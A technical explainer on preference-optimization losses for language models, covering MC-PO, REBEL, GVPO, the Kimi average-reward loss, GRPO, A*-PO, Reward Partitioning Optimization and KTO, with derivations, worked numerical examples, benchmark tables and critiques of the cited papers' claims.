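Hard negatives might cause likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues found was worst for pairs with similar internal representations. In a relevant test, Chen and colleagues added to each candidate set a copy of the preferred completion with two tokens swapped. DPO with this copy as the rejected completion fell to a win rate of 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.6% for DPO with a random candidate and 29.0% for MC-PO. They explain the result by saying that MC-PO favours negatives that are hard in meaning over near-copies of the text. But the kernel uses only the implicit reward, not meaning, so MC-PO may instead avoid near-copies because they lose implicit reward quickly once training has pushed them down a few times. Chen and colleagues do not report how the preferred completions' likelihood changed, so it is unclear whether MC-PO reduces displacement.

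### The online version

Chen and colleagues prove that their estimate of the gradient of log Z_θ(x) is unbiased if the preferred completion is sampled from p_θ. Their online version therefore divides training into three parts. At the start of each, the current model generates new completions, and a larger Llama model picks the best as the preferred one.

This satisfies neither assumption exactly. The best of six completions is not an ordinary draw from p_θ, and the likelihood term needs draws from the ideal model, which p_θ matches only once training has succeeded. New data still clearly helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, where the win rate rose from 66.9% to 72.63%. But DPO with new data and random negatives also reached 72.63% there. On Arena-Hard it reached 73.3%, compared with 77.7% for online MC-PO. The selection of negatives therefore helped only on Arena-Hard, and the newly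 generated completions account for the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2026), the version published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, presents MC-PO as its contribution and does not mention the online variant in its abstract.

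## Subtracting the average over a group of completions

NCA's targets are only as good as its estimate of the prompt constant. A squared loss can do without such an estimate, because the same constant is present in every completion of a prompt. Define the residual of a completion as its reward minus its implicit reward:

e(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Rearranging the reward formula shows that, for the ideal model, the residual equals V(x) for every completion. In the example with completions A, B and C (rewards of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1), the log-ratios are zero before training, so the residuals are 0, 1 and 2. For the ideal model, all three are 1.027. Training can therefore adjust the model to make a prompt's residuals equal, even when V(x) is unknown.

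### The variance of the residuals

With V(x) known, a pointwise squared loss over k completions would be the average of (e_i − V(x))². Suppose instead that we use whatever constant c makes the loss smallest for that prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = ē, the average residual, and the loss that remains is the variance of the residuals:

Var(e) = (1/k) Σ_i (e_i − ē)²

The same quantity also measures how far the residuals differ from one another. Averaging the squared difference over all k² ordered pairs gives

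(1/k²) Σ_i Σ_j (e_i − e_j)² = (2/k) Σ_i e_i² − 2ē² = 2 Var(e)

so the variance is half the mean squared difference over all pairs. For residuals of 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 2/3. The squared differences of the nine ordered pairs add up to 12, their mean is 4/3, and half of that is again 2/3. Subtracting a group's average and comparing every completion with every other are therefore one and the same loss.

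The fitted constant equals V(x) only when the model is ideal. The model in an earlier example gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.051, 0.800 and 0.149, which satisfied DPO's loss on C against A even though the model answered with B most of the time. The residuals for A and C are both 2.29, so a group containing only those two has zero variance and a fitted constant of 2.29, although V(x) is 1.027. Adding B, whose residual is 0.02, raises the variance to 1.15, above the 0.67 before training.

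### One pair at a time: REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use this loss with two completions per prompt. As in DPO, subtracting one completion from the other removes the constant, but REBEL fits the difference in rewards directly:

L_REBEL = [ β log( π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) − (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) ]²

This is (e₁ − e₂)². REBEL uses how much the winning completion won by, while DPO uses only which one won. For C against A, REBEL's loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by exactly 2, and a wider gap raises it. If a pair always has the same label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens in the winner's favour.

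In each round of REBEL training, the current model generates completions, a reward model scores them, and the squared loss fits the model to the differences in reward. The newly trained model becomes the reference for the next round. This procedure approximates mirror descent, which solves the KL-penalised problem repeatedly, each time measuring the penalty from the latest solution.

The table gives win rates against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge.

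| Model size | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.4 | | 77.6 | 78.1 |

The most informative comparison is with iterative DPO, which generates new completions in the same way as REBEL but turns the reward differences into hard labels and applies DPO's loss. REBEL leads it by 7.9 and 7.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 across three seeds, so keeping the size of the reward differences seems to help. REBEL's lead over PPO is smaller and vanishes for the largest model, where Gao and colleagues took PPO's score from another paper. REBEL is still more practical than PPO because it doesn't train a value network.

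Gao and colleagues compared the two losses on identical chat data. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate five completions for each UltraFeedback prompt and kept the best and the worst according to a reward model. After one round, REBEL's advantage was confined to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 48.3% for REBEL and 44.9% for DPO. The raw win rates were nearly equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%, as were those on Arena-Hard, at 34.5% and 34.0%. Two more rounds raised REBEL's length-controlled rate to 49.7% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0%, which Gao and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting.

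### A whole group: GVPO

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO* (group variance policy optimization), apply the variance to a group of any size. They start from the observation that most training methods change a model by a weighted sum of the gradients ∇log π_θ(y_i|x), and differ only in the weights w_i. The reward that a model implies for completion i is r̂_i + V(x), and its weighted sum over the group is

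Σ_i w_i (r̂_i + V(x)) = Σ_i w_i r̂_i + V(x) Σ_i w_i

If the weights for a prompt sum to zero, the unknown constant disappears. DPO's two weights are equal and opposite, so they meet this condition for a pair. GVPO meets it for k completions by subtracting an average from both the rewards and the implicit rewards:

w_i = (r_i − r̄) − (r̂_i − r̂_avg) = e_i − ē

∇L_GVPO = −β Σ_i w_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x)

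This is the gradient of half the sum of squared deviations, Σ(e_i − ē)²/2, which is the variance again apart from a constant factor.

The four completions in the section on candidate sets have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Before training, GVPO gives them weights of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. InfoNCA begins by slightly lowering the probability of the second-best completion, while GVPO raises the probability of every completion that scores above average. With matching temperatures, both losses are lowest when the differences between log-ratios equal the differences between scaled scores. GVPO's weights shrink as the model approaches that point, and a weight changes sign if its completion's log-ratio overshoots the target.

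Zhang and colleagues also expand the square into three parts: a reward term, the variance of log π_θ, and its covariance with log π_ref. Deleting either of the last two parts alone made the model produce incoherent text and score zero on every benchmark. They conclude that each part stabilises training. A simpler explanation is that the two parts belong to one log-ratio and make little sense separately. Without the variance, the loss is linear in log π_θ and has no minimum. Without the covariance, it pulls the sampled completions towards equal probabilities instead of towards the reference model. Deleting both parts leaves weights of r_i − r̄. The model trained with these weights improved at first, then diverged after about 10% of training.

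### The unique optimum and its conditions

Zhang and colleagues prove that only the ideal model minimises their loss. The variance under π_s, the distribution that supplies the completions, is zero only if every completion that π_s can produce has the same residual. If π_s can produce every completion that the reference model can, this shared residual must equal V(x), since probabilities sum to one. The condition on π_s looks easy to meet, because a softmax gives every token some probability.

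However, this proof has the same limitation as InfoNCA's. It averages over all completions, but training uses only a handful for each prompt. Lowering all the log-ratios in a group by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so likelihood displacement can still occur with GVPO.

Zhang and colleagues consider uniqueness an advantage over DPO, but DPO's optimum is also unique if the data give exact preference probabilities for every pair. GVPO's actual advantage is that it sets a finite target for each gap, as REBEL does. Having one best set of probabilities doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on a network's parameters will find it, so Zhang and colleagues' 2025 claim that uniqueness avoids suboptimal local minima and guarantees convergence does not follow. *GVPO++*, the extended version by Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), omits the claim about local minima.

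The other claimed benefit is freedom in choosing the source of completions. At the optimum, the residual is V(x) for every completion, regardless of its source. PPO and related methods correct for older samples with importance weights, which are ratios of probabilities like those in BRAIn. Practitioners clip the extreme weights, which biases the gradient. GVPO needs no such weights. When Zhang and colleagues mixed completions from earlier in training with new ones, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems was stable across the proportions they tried.

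Some sampling distributions are still better than others. Gao and colleagues bound how far REBEL can fall short of a rival model π, and part of the bound is proportional to √(Cε). Here ε is the average squared error of the fit on the sampled data, and C is the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the distribution supplying the second completion of each pair. If μ produces one of the rival's completions a thousand times less often than the rival does, C is at least 1,000, and this part of the bound is at least about 32 times as large as with C = 1. A completion with a tiny positive probability satisfies the condition in GVPO's theorem, but it will probably never appear in training.

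*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) exploited this freedom before *GVPO*. It trains language models with trajectory balance, a loss from research on generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. For completions, this loss is the squared difference between the residual and the prompt constant, up to a scale factor. Replacing the constant with the group's average residual gives the variance loss again. Some machines generate completions and store them in a buffer, while others train the model on completions drawn from the buffer by reward or by recency, so training does not have to wait for new text. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports training at least four times as fast, and better results than strong baselines on mathematics, preference tuning and automated red-teaming (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave). The speed comes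 from separating generation from training, and the loss matters because it still works on old completions.

### GVPO's results

Most of the evidence for GVPO comes from mathematics, where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The usual method for this kind of task is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GVPO and with eight other methods, generating five completions per prompt. The table shows the five strongest methods and GRPO, with accuracy on three of the five test sets and the average over all five.

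| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.68 | 38.55 | 64.00 | 35.02 |
| GRPO | 14.79 | 55.42 | 80.00 | 46.69 |
| Reinforce++ | 16.67 | 54.22 | 80.40 | 47.22 |
| GMPO | 19.58 | 50.60 | 82.20 | 47.48 |
| ReMax | 17.19 | 60.24 | 82.00 | 49.01 |
| GSPO | 18.33 | 61.44 | 81.60 | 49.31 |
| GVPO | 20.72 | 62.65 | 83.80 | 52.02 |

GVPO scores highest on all five test sets, averaging 5.3 points more than GRPO and 2.7 more than the next best method. This lead probably overstates its advantage. Zhang and colleagues also compared GVPO and GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using ten random seeds for each. GVPO again scored higher on every test set, but its average lead was only 1.2 points (42.9% to 41.7%). Tuning may explain part of GVPO's lead in the larger experiment. According to the 2025 paper, the other methods used the settings from their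 original publications, whereas GVPO's learning rate seems to have come from a search over four values.

*GVPO++* adds a test on Reasoning Gym, a collection of 104 kinds of puzzle whose answers a program can check. Starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GVPO beat GRPO in all five domains. The gap was widest in mathematics (63.9% to 37.5%) and narrowest in pattern recognition (30.1% to 25.7%). Both methods used the learning rate that worked best in the earlier GVPO experiments, which could have disadvantaged GRPO.

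The one comparison with DPO concerns summaries of Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues sampled completions from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored them with a reward model and trained a copy with each method. The reward model scored GVPO's summaries above human-written ones 79.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for DPO's. This measure is somewhat circular because the same reward model supplied the training scores, but other judges also favoured GVPO. In direct comparisons with DPO's summaries, GPT-4o chose GVPO's 69% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60%, DeepSeek-R1 75% and human raters, who judged 100 prompts, 66%. This is reasonable evidence that the scores provide useful information beyond which of two completions is better, as REBEL's lead over iterative DPO also suggests. But neither paper reports how far each model moved from the reference, so GVPO might simply have moved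 further.

The extended paper also uses the variance loss for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. The reward is log(π_teacher/π_ref) with β = 1. Its partition function is the sum of the teacher's probabilities, which is one, so the prompt constant is zero and the subtraction is unnecessary. It becomes necessary when Zhang and colleagues divide each log-ratio by a power of the completion's length, because the resulting distributions have unknown normalising constants. They add this length weighting because answers otherwise keep getting shorter. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student averaged 35.4% on the five mathematics tests, compared with 27.8% for an ordinary policy gradient. Versions of GVPO with little or no length weighting generally did worse, so the weighting probably explains much of the difference.

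### Moving the reference model

GVPO's mathematics runs, like REBEL, replace the reference with the latest model at every step. Zhang and colleagues work out what this does to the penalty. If every step reaches its optimum, n steps produce a model proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp(n r(x,y)/β)

where π₀ is the initial model. This is the ideal model for a single round with temperature β/n. In the example, ten rounds at β = 1 give C a probability above 99.99%, exactly as one round at β = 0.1 would.

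The penalty in these runs therefore limits each step but barely limits the total distance from the initial model. According to the 2025 paper, a step took six to eight minutes and a run took about 12 hours, so a run had about 100 steps. With β = 0.1, the effective temperature after 100 steps would be about 0.001. The model won't move as far as that temperature implies, because each step consists of only a few gradient updates. Still, the learning rate and the number of steps probably determine the final distance more than β does, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found that changing β made little difference.

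In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument for moving the reference. They construct a problem in which the initial model gives the best completion a probability of at least one in six. A plain policy gradient still needs exponentially many steps to get close to the best reward, because it first shifts probability to completions that are good but not the best, until the best one has almost no probability. A penalty for leaving the initial model does not prevent this, since any penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to stop the early loss. With a moving reference, training can use a strong penalty in each round and still reach the best completion eventually. Their guarantees for specific algorithms cover only simplified models with fixed features and a single trained layer.

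### Using the average reward as the constant

A cruder approach subtracts the average reward r̄ instead of the average residual. According to Huang and colleagues, the training of the language models Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2 used a loss of this kind:

L = E[ ( β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y) + r̄(x) )² ]

where the average runs over completions from the latest reference model. At the start of a round, the log-ratios are zero and the average reward equals the average residual. The two then part. The average residual changes as the model trains and reaches V(x) at the optimum, but the average reward stays fixed and is lower than V(x) unless all rewards are equal.

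A series expansion shows how much lower it is. Since V(x) is β log E[exp(r/β)], we can use exp(u) ≈ 1 + u + u²/2 for the exponential and log(1 + v) ≈ v − v²/2 for the logarithm. Keeping terms up to 1/β² inside the logarithm gives

V(x) ≈ β [ E[r]/β + E[r²]/(2β²) − E[r]²/(2β²) ] = mean + variance/(2β)

In the example, the mean reward under the reference model is 0.7 and the variance is 0.61.

| β | Mean reward | Mean + variance/(2β) | Exact V |
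|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.005 | 1.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 3.750 | 1.839 |

With β = 1, the correction removes most of the error. With β = 0.1, it increases the error and gives a value above 2, the highest reward, which V can never exceed. The expansion assumes that rewards vary little compared with β, but when β = 0.1 they vary by up to 20 times β.

An error in the constant changes the target of training. With β = 1 and a constant of 0.7, the target probabilities are 0.248, 0.405 and 0.734, which no model can match because they add up to 1.387. The closest fit, with squared errors weighted by the reference probabilities, is 0.225, 0.322 and 0.453. C gets 0.453 instead of the ideal 0.529, and B becomes more probable than before, although ideal training would make it slightly less probable. With β = 0.1, the closest fit gives C only about 72% instead of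 more than 99.99%.

Huang and colleagues express the distortion exactly. The loss with the average reward equals

Var(e) + β² · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)²

for each prompt. The first term is the variance that GVPO minimises, and the second is an additional pull towards the reference model. It arises because the average of r − r̄ is zero, while the average log-ratio over the reference model's completions is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which becomes negative as soon as the model moves.

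Changing the reference often keeps this gap small, but it takes more rounds. One hundred rounds at β = 10 have the same exact target as one round at β = 0.1. In the example, the average reward is never more than 0.05 below the constant at β = 10, but it is 1.14 below in the single round at β = 0.1. In the bounds of Huang and colleagues, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best possible reward grows as ε^(−7/2) with the average reward and as ε^(−3) with REBEL's pairs, so halving ε multiplies it by 11.3 and 8 respectively. These are upper limits for simplified models, so they do not prove that the average reward is slower in practice. The next section covers another version of the Kimi loss, which estimates V(x) from exponentiated rewards.

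### GRPO subtracts an average for a different reason

GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

w_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

The update multiplies this weight by a clipped importance weight and adds a separate KL penalty. Despite the resemblance, the average here does not approximate V(x). GRPO follows a policy gradient, and for completions drawn from the current model, the average of c ∇log π_θ(y|x) is zero for any constant c, because the probabilities sum to one. Subtracting 0.7, 1.027 or 100 from every reward in the example would therefore give the same average gradient. The choice affects only how much the gradient varies between samples, and a constant near the typical reward keeps that variation small. In the Kimi loss, by contrast, replacing 1.027 with 0.7 lowered the probability of completion C by about 8 percentage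 points.

Zhang and colleagues show that the two kinds of subtraction coincide when all completions come from the current model. GVPO's average gradient then points in the same direction as the policy gradient of the KL-penalised reward, and subtracting the average only reduces noise. With completions from any other source, the subtraction is needed to keep the unknown constant out of the loss.

Unlike GRPO, the variance loss does not divide by σ. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 1.118, so GRPO's weights are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give the same GRPO weights, but they make GVPO's initial weights ten times smaller. In the KL-penalised objective, dividing a prompt's rewards by σ is the same as multiplying β by σ for that prompt, so prompts whose completions barely differ in quality receive a weaker penalty relative to their rewards. Zhang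 and colleagues leave out the division because it does not follow from the ideal solution, and they cite earlier work that found it mixes up a prompt's difficulty with the quality of its answers.

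## Estimating the constant from sampled rewards

Subtracting a group average removes the prompt constant V(x), but training then has to compare several completions of a prompt at once. With an estimate of V(x), the model can be trained on one completion at a time using a pointwise squared loss. Sampling from the reference model makes this estimate possible, because Z(x) is an average over that model's completions. The estimate's accuracy depends on β and on how the rewards are distributed.

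### The estimator

Draw n completions from π_ref, score them and compute

Ẑ(x) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β)

V̂(x) = β log Ẑ(x)

The formula contains no reference probabilities because likely completions already appear more often in the sample. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z(x) therefore depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference model, so two prompts with the same distribution have the same constant. As a function of 1/β, Z(x) is the moment generating function of the rewards, which statisticians have worked out for many common distributions.

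If another model μ wrote the completions, each term needs an importance weight:

Ẑ(x) = (1/n) Σ_i [π_ref(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x)] exp(r(x,y_i)/β)

In the example with completions A, B and C (rewards of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1), suppose that the completions are sampled from μ with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, instead of the reference model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The unweighted average of exp(r) then tends to 4.710, while the true Z is 2.793. The weights are 2.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C, so a single weighted draw gives 2.500, 2.718 or 2.956, and the average of these values under μ is exactly Z.

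A single weighted draw has a standard deviation of 0.18 here, compared with 2.42 for a draw from the reference model, because μ happens to be close to the ideal model. If μ were the ideal model, every draw would give exactly Z. But nobody has the ideal model before training, and with real text the weights are as erratic as those in BRAIn. For the GPT-4 completions in UltraFeedback, the weights are not available at all.

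### How many samples it takes

Suppose that the rewards of a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Then exp(r/β) has a log-normal distribution, with

E[exp(r/β)] = exp(m/β + σ²/(2β²))

E[exp(r/β)²] = exp(2m/β + 2σ²/β²)

The first line is Z(x), so V(x) is exactly m + σ²/(2β). Dividing the second line by the square of the first and subtracting one gives the variance of a single draw relative to Z²:

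exp(σ²/β²) − 1

Averaging n draws divides this by n. The table shows how quickly the cost rises as β falls, with σ = 1.

| β | Relative variance of one draw | Draws needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 172 |
| 0.5 | 53.6 | 5,360 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 7.2 × 10^12 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^45 |

For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues say that a reasonable estimate takes about 10^40 samples. Their appendix derives this figure from n = exp(σ²/β²) = e^100, but e^100 is 2.7 × 10^43, so the figure is too small by a factor of about 2,700. Even e^100 samples would leave Ẑ with a standard error as large as Z.

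In another respect, both numbers are too large, because a few extremely rare draws account for nearly all of the variance and an estimate can usually be decent without them. With β = 0.1, half of Z comes from completions whose rewards are more than ten standard deviations above the mean. About one draw in 10^23 has a reward that high, so 10^24 draws would usually put Ẑ within a factor of about two of Z, and V̂ within about 0.07 of V. That is still far too many draws to be practical, but it is some 20 orders of magnitude fewer than the variance implies.

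Small samples also fail in a different way from the one these figures suggest. Matrenok and colleagues give the standard deviation of V̂ as

(β/√n) · √(exp(σ²/β²) − 1)

With ten draws and β = 0.1, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^20. But V̂ always lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the sample, so it cannot vary nearly that much. The derivation assumes that n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²). Ten draws do not meet this condition, although the paper uses ten when comparing noise levels. In this setting, the estimate is actually fairly steady but far too low. V̂ is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean reward, give or take roughly half a standard deviation, while the true V is 5 standard deviations above it.

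Real rewards may not behave like this. A reward model may never give a score ten standard deviations above its average, in which case the true constant is lower and the estimate is closer to it. The error depends mostly on the upper tail of the rewards, which is the hardest part of the distribution to estimate from a small sample.

### Why the estimate tends to be low

Ẑ is right on average, but V̂ isn't. The logarithm curves downwards, so an overestimate of Z raises log Ẑ by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it (an instance of Jensen's inequality). With one draw, V̂ is simply that completion's reward, so its average in the example is the mean reward of 0.700. With two draws the average of V̂ is 0.837, with four it is 0.928, and it approaches the true value of 1.027 only as the sample grows. For large n, the bias is roughly

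−(β/2n) × (relative variance of one draw)

Underestimating the constant makes every target too high. The pointwise target for the log-ratio is (r − V̂)/β, so the target probabilities of all completions add up to Z/Ẑ instead of one. In the normal example with ten draws and β = 0.1, each target probability is typically too high by a factor of about 10^16.

Matrenok and colleagues address the problem by transforming the rewards so that the constant is known in advance. Another option is to use rewards that have no long tail.

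### A*-PO: right-or-wrong rewards

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, apply the plain estimator to mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, then

V(x) = β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β))

so estimating the constant amounts to estimating p. Their method, A*-PO, has two stages:

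1. Before training, the reference model writes N = 8 completions for each prompt, and the formula for V̂(x) turns their rewards into a constant. This needs no gradients and runs on fast text-generation software.
2. During training, the current model writes one completion per prompt, and the loss [β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − V̂(x))]² updates the model.

The second stage uses the Kimi loss but replaces the average reward with an average of exponentiated rewards. The reference model stays fixed, unlike in the Kimi training. The "optimal advantage" in the title is the difference r − V(x).

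The experiments use a temperature of β₁ = 1/2 to estimate the constant and β₂ = 0.001 in the loss. The table shows the constant each temperature would give for problems of varying difficulty.

| Reference model's success rate p | V with β = 1/2 | V with β = 0.001 | Chance that all eight samples are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.139 | 0.997 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.477 | 0.999 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.717 | 0.999 | 0.4% |
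| 0.90 | 0.955 | 1.000 | almost zero |

With β = 0.001, the true constant is close to 1 for any problem that the reference model ever solves. The estimate is close to 1 if at least one sample is correct and 0 otherwise, so for a problem with p = 0.05 it would be almost a full point too low two times out of three. With β = 1/2, the error for the same problem when no sample is correct is only 0.139.

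Brantley and colleagues prove a bound on the error: with high probability, |V̂ − V| is at most a multiple of

β · min(exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v) · √(log(number of prompts)/N)

where v is the lowest success rate on any prompt. (The full bound also includes the permitted chance of failure inside the logarithm.) The important part is 1/v, which would stop the error from exploding as β shrinks. This part has a gap, however. Its proof limits the slope of V between the true success rate and the sampled one, and the slope can be much steeper than 1/v allows if the sampled rate is zero. For p = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the 1/v part puts the error at a few hundredths, whereas eight wrong answers produce an error of 0.997. The bound needs enough samples to make a complete miss unlikely.

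### Why the wrong constant does little harm in A*-PO

Estimating the constant at one temperature and using it at another looks like a serious mistake. For a problem with p = 0.5, the constant at β₁ is 0.717. At β₂ = 0.001, the loss then sets a target log-ratio of (1 − 0.717)/0.001 = 283 for a correct completion. The ideal target is log 2 = 0.693, which doubles the probability of every correct completion. The total probability of correct completions starts at 0.5, so no model can more than double it. On a fixed set of completions, the loss would push every correct one towards an impossible target.

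A*-PO avoids this problem because the current model writes the completions, so adding a constant to every residual leaves the average gradient unchanged, as in GRPO. Brantley and colleagues rely on the same cancellation in a proof for a simplified class of models. Each batch of 256 prompts supplies two updates of 128, so the completions are slightly out of date by the second update and the cancellation is approximate. V̂ still mainly reduces noise, and training can head towards the ideal model even if V̂ does not equal β log Z(x).

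Their ablations fit this reading. As β₁ goes to infinity, V̂ approaches the reference model's average reward. Results improved as they lowered β₁ from infinity towards 1/8. To reduce noise, the constant should be close to the success rate of the model being trained, which soon exceeds that of the reference model. They expect a very small β₁ to worsen results, since V̂ would approach 1 for every problem with at least one correct sample, a success rate the model cannot reach.

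Increasing N from 1 to 32 also helped, with little gain on MATH500 beyond 8. Brantley and colleagues suggest that this is because the trained models' accuracy lies between the reference model's Pass@4 and Pass@8. These are the chances that at least one of four or eight attempts is right. Their formal guarantee, by contrast, treats V̂ as an estimate of the true constant and assumes one β throughout. In that analysis, the shortfall due to sampling shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

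### A*-PO's results

The clearest benefit is speed. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the times include the first stage.

| Method | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | KL from reference | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.8 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 39.6 | | |
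| PPO | 74.4 | 30.9 | 34.0 | 55.5 | 0.133 | 20.5 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 0.172 | 20.2 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 34.6 | 34.7 | 56.9 | 0.124 | 14.7 |
| A*-PO | 76.2 | 34.6 | 34.3 | 56.3 | 0.078 | 11.0 |

A*-PO's lead on MATH500 is within the sampling error, since a score near 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. The four methods are about equally accurate, but A*-PO takes roughly half as long to train as PPO and GRPO and ends closer to the reference model. With the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, accuracy was again similar and A*-PO stayed closest to the reference. Training took just under half as long as with GRPO, but about 65% as long as with PPO. With long reasoning chains of up to 16,384 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% on four sets of competition problems after A*-PO, 21.5% after PPO and 21.0% after GRPO. Training took 49 hours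 with A*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO.

The GRPO runs used only two completions per prompt, which made the group average noisy. A larger group might have been more accurate, but even slower. There is no comparison with DPO.

The first stage also identifies problems that may be too hard to learn from. When Brantley and colleagues dropped the problems with no correct answer among eight samples, training took 28% less time and accuracy on MATH500 was slightly higher. The estimate of the constant is also least reliable for these problems.

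### Reward Partitioning Optimization

A*-PO can sample freely from the reference model and, later, from the current one. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, attempt something harder, which is to estimate the constant from the scored completions that a dataset happens to contain. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization, groups the dataset by prompt and then repeats four steps for each completion y_i in a batch:

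1. Compute its log-probability under the current model and under the reference model.
2. Estimate Z(x) from all completions of the same prompt in the dataset.
3. Set the target t_i = (r_i − V̂(x))/τ, where τ is the temperature called β elsewhere and V̂(x) = τ log Ẑ(x).
4. Update the model to reduce ½ (log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)) − t_i)².

Up to a scale factor, this is the pointwise squared loss. It trains no second model, and its gradient does not pass through V̂. The difficulty is in the second step, where both the equation and the algorithm as printed give

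Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r(x,y_j)/τ)

with a sum over the observed completions only, not over all possible ones. An average over samples from the reference model would have 1/n in place of π_ref(y_j|x).

With this substitution, the target probability of completion i is π_ref(y_i|x) exp(t_i) = π_ref(y_i|x) exp(r_i/τ)/Ẑ(x). The numerators sum to Ẑ(x) over the observed completions, so the targets sum to exactly one. A model that matched these targets would therefore give all of its probability to those few completions and none to any other answer. The table shows this calculation for four completions with τ = 1 and log-probabilities near −200, which is typical of a few hundred tokens.

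| Reward | Reference log-probability | Target log-ratio, printed formula | Target probability, printed formula | Target log-ratio, average of exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −204 | 198.9 | 0.006 | 0.946 |
| 2 | −200 | 197.9 | 0.118 | −0.054 |
| 1 | −202 | 196.9 | 0.006 | −1.054 |
| 0 | −196 | 195.9 | 0.870 | −2.054 |

Under the printed formula, the worst completion should end up with 87% of the probability because the reference model was most likely to write it. At the start of training, the push on each completion's log-probability equals its target log-ratio. This is 198.9 for the best completion and 195.9 for the worst, a difference of about 1.5%. The model would therefore learn to imitate all four completions almost equally, and the rewards would have almost no effect.

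The sample average gives reasonable targets, identical to NCA's. On UltraFeedback, both methods' targets are probably too low, because most completions come from models far better than the small ones in this study. When a prompt has only one completion, the sample average sets V̂ equal to that completion's reward, so the target log-ratio is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The paper gives only the printed formula, and its results do not show which version was used. When Faye and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, performance fell noticeably, which is hard to explain if rewards barely affect the loss. Training may have used a sample average, or log-probabilities averaged over tokens instead of summed. Averaging over tokens would give log-probabilities near −1 instead of −200, and the printed formula would then produce moderate targets. On the other hand, the method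 did particularly well on measures of word overlap with highly rated completions, as one would expect from imitation.

### KTO and its reference point

Faye and colleagues compare their method with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). DRO trains a second model to predict V(x). Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO in 2024 for data in which each completion has only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO does not estimate V(x) or need two completions of the same prompt.

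Let ℓ be the log-ratio of a completion. In the description by Faye and colleagues, KTO compares it with a reference point, the average log-ratio over completions from the current model:

z₀ = E[log(π_θ(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))] = KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

A good completion has value λ_D σ(β(ℓ − z₀)) and a bad one has value λ_U σ(β(z₀ − ℓ)). Training maximises the average value. Developers can set the weights λ_D and λ_U to count losses more heavily than gains. This idea comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point and dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

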